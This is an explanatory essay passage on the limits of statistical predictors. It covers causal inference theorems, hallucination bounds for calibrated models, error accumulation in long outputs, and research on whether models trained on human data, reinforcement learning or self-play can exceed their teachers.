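Even a predictor with exactly the right probabilities would have limits, because the data may not contain enough information to answer a question. Theorists have proved such limits for questions about causes and for facts that rarely appear in the data. A third argument often cited alongside these, that errors must accumulate in any long text, depends on assumptions that usually fail.

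### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on the mathematics of causation, divides questions about cause and effect into three levels:

- Seeing: what does a symptom suggest about a disease?
- Doing: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Imagining: my headache has gone, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl argues that statistical data alone can't show what effect an action would have. For example, a shop can't tell from its past prices and sales alone how much it would sell if it doubled the price tomorrow, because it may have raised prices only when demand was high.

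*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary drug to illustrate the difference between correlation and causation. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.

A quarter of these patients have a natural resistance to the disease. Nearly all the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, so most of the people who take it are resistant. The drug helps them but kills everyone else. The mechanisms in the example give these survival rates:

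| Patients | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 32% |
| High blood pressure | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 1.6% | 31% |

A perfect predictor would learn every number in this table. It would correctly predict that a patient who took the drug would survive, but a health official who treated that prediction as advice would kill many people.

In this case the records are enough to answer the official's question if we also know that the doctors' decisions depended only on blood pressure and chance. That is causal knowledge, and the table doesn't contain it. With it, we can calculate that giving everyone the drug would save about 25% of the patients (24% × 100% + 76% × 1.6%), since about 24% have high blood pressure.

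Questions about what would have happened under different circumstances are even harder to answer. Of the patients who survived without the drug, about 89% would have died if they had taken it. No trial could measure this percentage directly, because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

### Two worlds with the same records

Bareinboim and colleagues also describe two worlds that we could not tell apart from any number of records. In the first, one fair coin flip determines whether a patient gets a treatment and another determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second, two hidden traits, A and B, are each present in half of patients and determine everything else.

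| Trait A | Trait B | Treated | Recovered | Would recover if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both worlds, half the patients are treated, and half of each group recovers. But if everyone were treated, 50% would recover in the first world and 75% in the second, because in the second world the only patients who need the treatment to recover never get it.

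A predictor trained on a billion records from either world would learn the same four probabilities and reach the same loss. A bias towards simplicity might favour the first world, which has a shorter description, but the records contain no evidence that this choice is correct.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalises the example. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any set of causal mechanisms, another set produces the same observations but different results for some action. They also prove that, for almost any set of mechanisms, even the results of every possible experiment would leave open some questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

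The theorem applies to any learner that only observes, including a human statistician, so the limit isn't specific to neural networks. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums up this limit as the principle that correlation never implies causation "absent assumptions". With a correct assumption, such as the one about the doctors, observations can settle many causal questions.

### What reports of experiments add

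A language model's training text includes reports of experiments, as well as tables of who took a drug and who recovered. Suppose researchers in the second world gave the treatment to a random half of their patients, and an article reports that 75% of the treated patients recovered, compared with 50% of the rest. A model can learn the effect of the treatment from the article. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the text contains the result of an action. The theorem still applies to treatments that nobody has tested.

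Some critics reply that a model which learns this way only repeats what experimenters have already found. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system trained only by imitation could learn to run its own experiments. The simulated world had five variables, A to E, with different causal links in every episode. An expert program changed each variable in turn to find which others it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network to copy the expert's actions.

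During training, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests the main influence on E ran through D. Although the network now had to make its own changes, it still came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than simple correlation-based rules did. In a further experiment, it failed to work out the causal links when it could only observe.

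Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the same strategy to new cases.

The expert's demonstrations showed actions and their results, so they gave the network more to learn from than the records of the two worlds do. Lampinen and colleagues still call passive learning "inherently limited". But a model that has learned how to experiment can obtain an answer missing from its training data if it is part of a system that lets it act. Pearl's limit then applies to what can be determined before the model acts.

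### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model if it stays close to optimal under a large enough range of changes to its environment. In their setting, the agent finds out what has changed and has to make a good decision without retraining.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To judge the patients' risks well from the first day, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

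The proof works by extracting the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a doctor scores a point for correctly guessing whether a patient is ill, and hears that an accident has infected a random share of the ward. As that share rises from zero, an ideal doctor switches from guessing "healthy" to guessing "ill" when the chance of illness passes 50%. If the switch comes at a share of 37.5%, the doctor must believe in a normal illness rate r for which

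0.375 + 0.625 × r = 0.5

so r is 20%. The full proof uses many switching points like this one to recover all the causal links that affect the agent's score.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Here the model consists of the probability P that a given action in a given situation leads to a given outcome. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal each probability to within

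√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time, the formula gives these maximum errors, in percentage points:

| Sub-goals (n) | At least 90% as successful as the best agent | At least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 23.6 | No useful limit |
| 101 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 7.1 |

Even an agent that usually fails at very long tasks must therefore know a lot about its environment, if its failure rate is within the limit in the last column. But it may know little about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, an agent that achieves 90% of the best success rate on tasks with 101 sub-goals could misjudge that probability by 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times its true value.

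Richens and colleagues also prove that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which next action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

Both theorems have strict conditions. The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't alter the environment. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can see its whole environment and that the rules never change, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with a partial view. An agent "contains" a model here in the weak sense that someone could work one out from its choices. Its network need not hold a separate map that a probe could read, like the one in Othello-GPT.

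Neither theorem shows that training on prediction will produce such an agent. The network trained on Manhattan's shortest taxi routes predicted new routes almost perfectly but failed after small detours, so it did not meet the theorems' conditions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't determine one. Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, this means a fully adaptable agent must get some of its knowledge from acting, from reports of other people's actions or from correct assumptions built into its design.

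### Birthdays that appear once

Data can also contain too little information to settle an ordinary fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

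Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that good prediction makes some hallucinations unavoidable. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. For example, when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on 30% of those days. Pretraining encourages calibration because matching real frequencies minimizes average loss.

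Suppose a collection of text contains ten statements about birthdays. Five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and the other two are each about someone mentioned only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements about people mentioned only once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about somebody new. If many people are mentioned only once, there are probably many others who aren't mentioned at all.

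If a calibrated model generates birthday statements with the same frequencies as real text, about 20% of them will be about people whose birthdays are not in its training data. No pattern connects a name with a date, so the model can only guess among 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. About 19.9% of its birthday statements will therefore be false, even though every statement in its training data was true.

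Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate, but the estimate improves with more data. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". By their formula, if 20% of 100 million training examples are facts that appear once, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least about 18.0%. They also prove that an efficient method can keep the rate below about 20.1%.

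The argument applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts one token at a time. But it covers only arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in its data, such as the titles of well-known books, or to get arithmetic wrong.

Mistakes of those kinds must have other causes. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts, although there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a chain of thought, spelled the word letter by letter and got it right.

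The formal definition of a hallucination also differs from the everyday one. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, truth is defined only by the source of the training text. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination.

### How a model can escape the bound

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound doesn't apply to it because it isn't calibrated to ordinary text, in which people who mention a birthday usually give the date. A language model can also search for a fact or decline to answer.

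OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after post-training with reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala see this as consistent with their theory, since developers give up some calibration in return for fewer falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after post-training to how tests are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

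One proposal is to tell the model how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty for mistakes to match. For a threshold of 90%, a correct answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose 9. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. This changes what developers reward and doesn't require a different architecture or optimiser.

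### Whether errors must accumulate

The third argument is about generating text and would apply even to a model that had all the relevant facts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces its best-known form to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
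|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that no error can be corrected.

Some tokens are riskier than others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Suppose only those tokens could go seriously wrong, each with a probability of 1%. A text of 1,000 tokens would then be right about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. At 10,000 tokens, the 40% would fall to about 0.01%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this conclusion by supposing that the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the text. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't fitted their formula to data.

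Errors aren't independent either, and one can lead to more. A model trains on text written by people but generates by continuing its own, so after a mistake it may be continuing text unlike what it trained on. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) uses results from imitation learning to show that total error may grow anywhere from linearly to quadratically with the text's length. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which earlier errors raise the chance of later ones, though it too is only a rough model without measured values.

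The assumption about repair matters most. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate per step, and a program can check the work after every 100 steps. The model gets a block of 100 steps right in about 37% of attempts, so it needs an average of 2.7 attempts per block, or about 2,700 steps for the whole task. Without the checks, it would almost never succeed. With them, a longer task takes proportionally more steps, but the chance of success no longer falls toward zero. This requires a reliable check, such as a set of tests for a computer program.

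Some errors can be corrected without a checker. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a model answered each school maths problem several times and the most common answer was taken as final. This raised accuracy by 17.9 points without retraining, because correct attempts tended to agree while wrong ones differed. The method doesn't help when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

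Recent results on long tasks also count against LeCun's formula as a general law. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored high on ARC-AGI-3, where a wrong move often helps the player work out the rules of the game. The formula fits much better when a single mistake ruins the answer and the model gets no feedback, as in Apple's Tower of Hanoi test.

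## Whether a predictor can surpass the people it learns from

People often argue that a language model trained on human text can at best match those who wrote it. Training rewards the model for giving high probability to what a person wrote, so being cleverer than that person seems to earn no extra reward.

### Predicting a text and writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replied that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes, and one line reads "8,633, 89, 97". The author only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model predicting the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it, which becomes impractical when the primes have hundreds of digits.

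Another example in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits and is practically impossible to reverse. An author can choose eight random letters, run the function once, and write the hash before the letters. To predict the letters, a model would have to reverse the function or try up to 209 billion strings. A model that can do neither does best by giving each letter a probability of 1/26, for a total loss of 26.1. A model that could reverse the function would have a loss of zero, so the objective still rewards improvement far beyond the author's abilities.

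Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the researchers themselves may not have been able to predict. Predicting which mistake someone will make also takes more knowledge than making it.

This is a good answer to the claim that the training objective stops rewarding improvement at human level, but it doesn't show that any model will surpass that level. Yudkowsky acknowledges that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. One critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to think that existing architectures could ever predict so well. Another objected to the post's statement that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. The critic argued that brains also predict what their senses will detect, and there is no limit to how well they could do it, so the comparison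 makes sense only at a particular level of performance. Yudkowsky agreed that the general comparison would be false and said he hadn't meant it. He was answering only the claim that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it.

A superhuman predictor might also write no better than a human. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays someone so accurately that she makes all of that person's mistakes. A model that perfectly predicts a weak chess player's blunders will blunder just as often when it generates a game. To get better play, someone has to change how they use or train the model.

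### Chess models that beat their teachers

The simplest change is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable outputs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with 50-million-parameter transformers trained on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. It received the moves as text, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict the next character.

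The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 surpassed those players, but only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, both reached roughly 1,500. The 1,000 model's rating was about 1,450, a 450-point lead with which it should score about 93% against the strongest player in its training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. These ratings are approximate because they come from 300 games per model against a chess program rather than people.

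*Transcendence* explains the effect by comparing low temperature to a majority vote. Suppose the training data come from three players, and each position offers one good move and one bad one. Each player chooses the good move in 70% of positions, independently of the others, and always plays the same move in the same position. A perfect predictor gives each move a probability equal to the share of players who choose it.

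| Players who know the good move | Share of positions | Good moves at temperature 1 | Good moves near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 33% | 0% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All positions | 100% | 70% | 78.4% |

At temperature 1, the model is exactly as good as its teachers. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that samples from the average of its teachers' choices can't beat the best of them. Near temperature 0, the model in the example finds the good move in 78.4% of positions. With 11 such teachers, it would find the good move in about 92%.

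The vote can also fail:

- If all three players learned from the same bad book, they make the same mistakes, and the model stays at 70%.
- If each player is right in only 40% of positions, the majority is right in only 35%.
- If one player is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best player.

In the chess position from the discussion of Sutton, for example, 70% of players chose the worse move, so lowering the temperature would reduce the model's chance of winning from 39% to 30%.

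Zhang and colleagues think the 1,500 model failed because its training data lacked diversity. In positions common enough to compare, the players in that data varied less in their choices than players in the other two sets. A player rated 1,000 may be like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, while players rated 1,500 may share gaps in their knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation across three data sets.

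The improvement was concentrated in certain positions. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, where the model presumably avoided a serious blunder. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as "just denoising of errors" and not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two other ways a model can exceed every individual teacher: selection, in which it learns each subject from the people who know it, and generalisation, in which it combines their knowledge. A model trained on the writing of doctors and tax lawyers could answer a question about the tax treatment of a medical device better than most people in either group. The taxonomy doesn't cover models discovering skills that none of their teachers had.

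### Training on answers that a program can check

When most people are wrong, a majority vote can't help, but reinforcement learning on checkable answers can, because the score doesn't depend on what people would have written. A program gives a response 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the objective as the average score of the model's own responses.

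Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20% of the time, a popular wrong answer 50% of the time, and other wrong answers 30% of the time. If people's answers have the same frequencies, training on their text doesn't change these probabilities, and lowering the temperature to zero makes the model give the popular wrong answer every time.

With the new objective, the average score is 0.2. A model typically computes a raw number for each option and converts them into probabilities. The slope of the average score with respect to an option's raw number is the option's probability times the difference between its score and the average.

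| Answer | Probability | Score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 |
| Popular but wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.10 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06 |

A step in the direction of these slopes makes the right answer more probable and all the wrong ones less probable. With enough steps, the right answer's probability approaches 1, even though most people get the question wrong. In practice, the program estimates the slopes from a sample of responses.

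After this training, the model's probabilities are no longer forecasts of what a person would write, so "statistical predictor" doesn't describe all of its training, and human performance is not a limit in principle. Yue and colleagues point out that in games such as Go, reinforcement learning has found new strategies and surpassed people. But the model has to produce a right answer before training can reinforce it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 99.8% of batches of 16 attempts will contain no success. GRPO learns by comparing the scores within a batch, so it learns nothing from a batch where every score is zero. The base model's abilities could therefore limit what the trained model can do.

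### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue and colleagues looked for this ceiling by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model might solve problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%, while the same model after reinforcement learning solves A in 90% and B never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

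They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with several families of models. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

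Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's working for 25 of the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found correct reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of them. The programming tests are also very hard to pass by guessing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes such losses to training that can commit the model to a wrong approach on problems the base model solves only occasionally.

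Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to predict the written reasoning of a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts the two were allowed. So although reinforcement learning mostly didn't add abilities in these experiments, imitation did, because the stronger model wrote better reasoning than the base model could.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a small programming language based on a video game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, as the argument about zero scores predicts.

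They then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This raised the model's score above zero, but it still almost never wrote a fully correct program. Next they switched to a score that rewarded only full solutions. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were correct. Then accuracy rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved all the test problems.

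The base model might have had the ability all along but succeeded too rarely for the test to detect it. It failed about 12,800 times across the 100 test problems, but a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail that many times in a row in more than a quarter of such experiments. Yue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own measure, since random typing would eventually produce any correct solution. Whether a model already has an ability therefore depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. By any practical standard, Sun and colleagues' model learned to do something it couldn't do before.

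Combining familiar skills may produce many such cases. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the task about six times in a million attempts, so 128 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time. This looks like a new ability, although training only made existing skills more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds complex reasoning this way, from smaller tasks that the model can already solve. In experiments reported in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning combined skills successfully when the model had already learned each one.

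There is less evidence that reinforcement learning finds entirely new strategies. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model's accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%, but its accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a different approach from the one it had practised. Sun and colleagues also found that such cases remained the hardest. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that in many settings reinforcement learning needs a base model that already gives reasonable probability to good answers.

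### A few different words

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a response account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. They used a model with 4 billion parameters and 120 problems from AIME, the American maths competition. Reinforcement learning had raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They tried to get the same gain by sharpening the base model, sampling whole responses in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This is similar to lowering the temperature in the chess experiment. Sharpening helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME, so reinforcement learning had done more than amplify the base model's most probable answers.

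They then let the base model write the response, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token. The models disagreed at only about 4% of tokens, but these substitutions raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, was alone enough to produce 35% of the gain.

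The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning once something else made a few decisions for it. But those decisions changed everything that followed, and the responses became almost twice as long. The combination also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with the trained model's 61.4%. The loss of breadth that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be a side effect of current training methods, not a necessary consequence of improving accuracy.

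### Records that nobody had reached

A new mathematical result is a stricter test of the imitation ceiling, because a model can't copy an answer that nobody has found. Some program search results pass this test, including AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication method and the arrangement of 27 circles that Cognizant's agent found.

A short program can check the circle record by confirming that none of the 351 pairs of circles overlap, that every circle lies inside the square, and that the radii add up to the claimed total. A long proof in ordinary mathematical language is much harder to check because a single false step can be difficult to find.

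These records are strong evidence that a system built around a language model can surpass everything in its training text, at least on some problems. They are weaker evidence about the model alone, because an evaluator discards the failures and the system needs only one success in many attempts, which is close to what pass@k measures. For this kind of research, a model that occasionally produces an unusual idea may be more useful than one that reliably gives the standard answer. If so, the loss of variety during reinforcement learning could matter more in such research than in ordinary use.

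### Learning to predict without human data

The imitation argument doesn't apply if there is nobody to imitate. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two small transformers together, a generator and a learner, from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language that can express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the learner practises predicting their output one byte at a time. They present this as a practical relative of Solomonoff induction.

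The generator learns by reinforcement learning, so it needs a score for how useful a program is. The score measures how closely the gradient from the program's output lines up with the way the learner's parameters have been changing. Output the learner has already mastered scores low because it produces almost no gradient, and random output scores low because its gradient points in an unrelated direction. Rewarding programs for output that is hard to predict wouldn't work, because random bytes are the hardest to predict and the learner can learn nothing from them.

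Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data without further training. As they used more computation, its loss fell predictably on text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA. The learner improved much more slowly with programs drawn at random from the same language, so the generator's choices mattered. The generator was writing programs for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, while random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one.

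The learner could also pick up rules from examples in its prompt. It reversed strings and looked up paired items almost perfectly. When adding numbers, it began by copying earlier bytes. After about four examples it got the lower half of the binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right.

Only a general ability to find patterns such as repetition and nesting transferred. Practice on programs cannot teach a model which city is the capital of France, and Cowsik and colleagues say such facts must come from contact with the world. Human knowledge was sometimes better even for patterns, since training on artificial grammars designed to resemble language gave better results on text and code, though worse ones on images, music and speech.

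In Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it*, Yoav Levine, who supervised the work, says it disproved the assumption that a model must first see enormous amounts of real data to learn anything useful. That overstates the work's novelty, since the paper cites a 2025 study by Peter Bloem that had already found some transfer from random computation to real data. The new experiment also wasn't completely isolated from real data, because the researchers used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, although they never trained on either.

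All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and none of them surpassed people at anything. Self-play may be more immediately useful as preparation for ordinary training. When Cowsik and colleagues trained a self-taught model on real sound recordings, it needed 320 million tokens to converge, compared with 496 million for a model that started from random parameters. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These savings exclude the computation spent on self-play, and most of the difference in loss had disappeared by the end of training.
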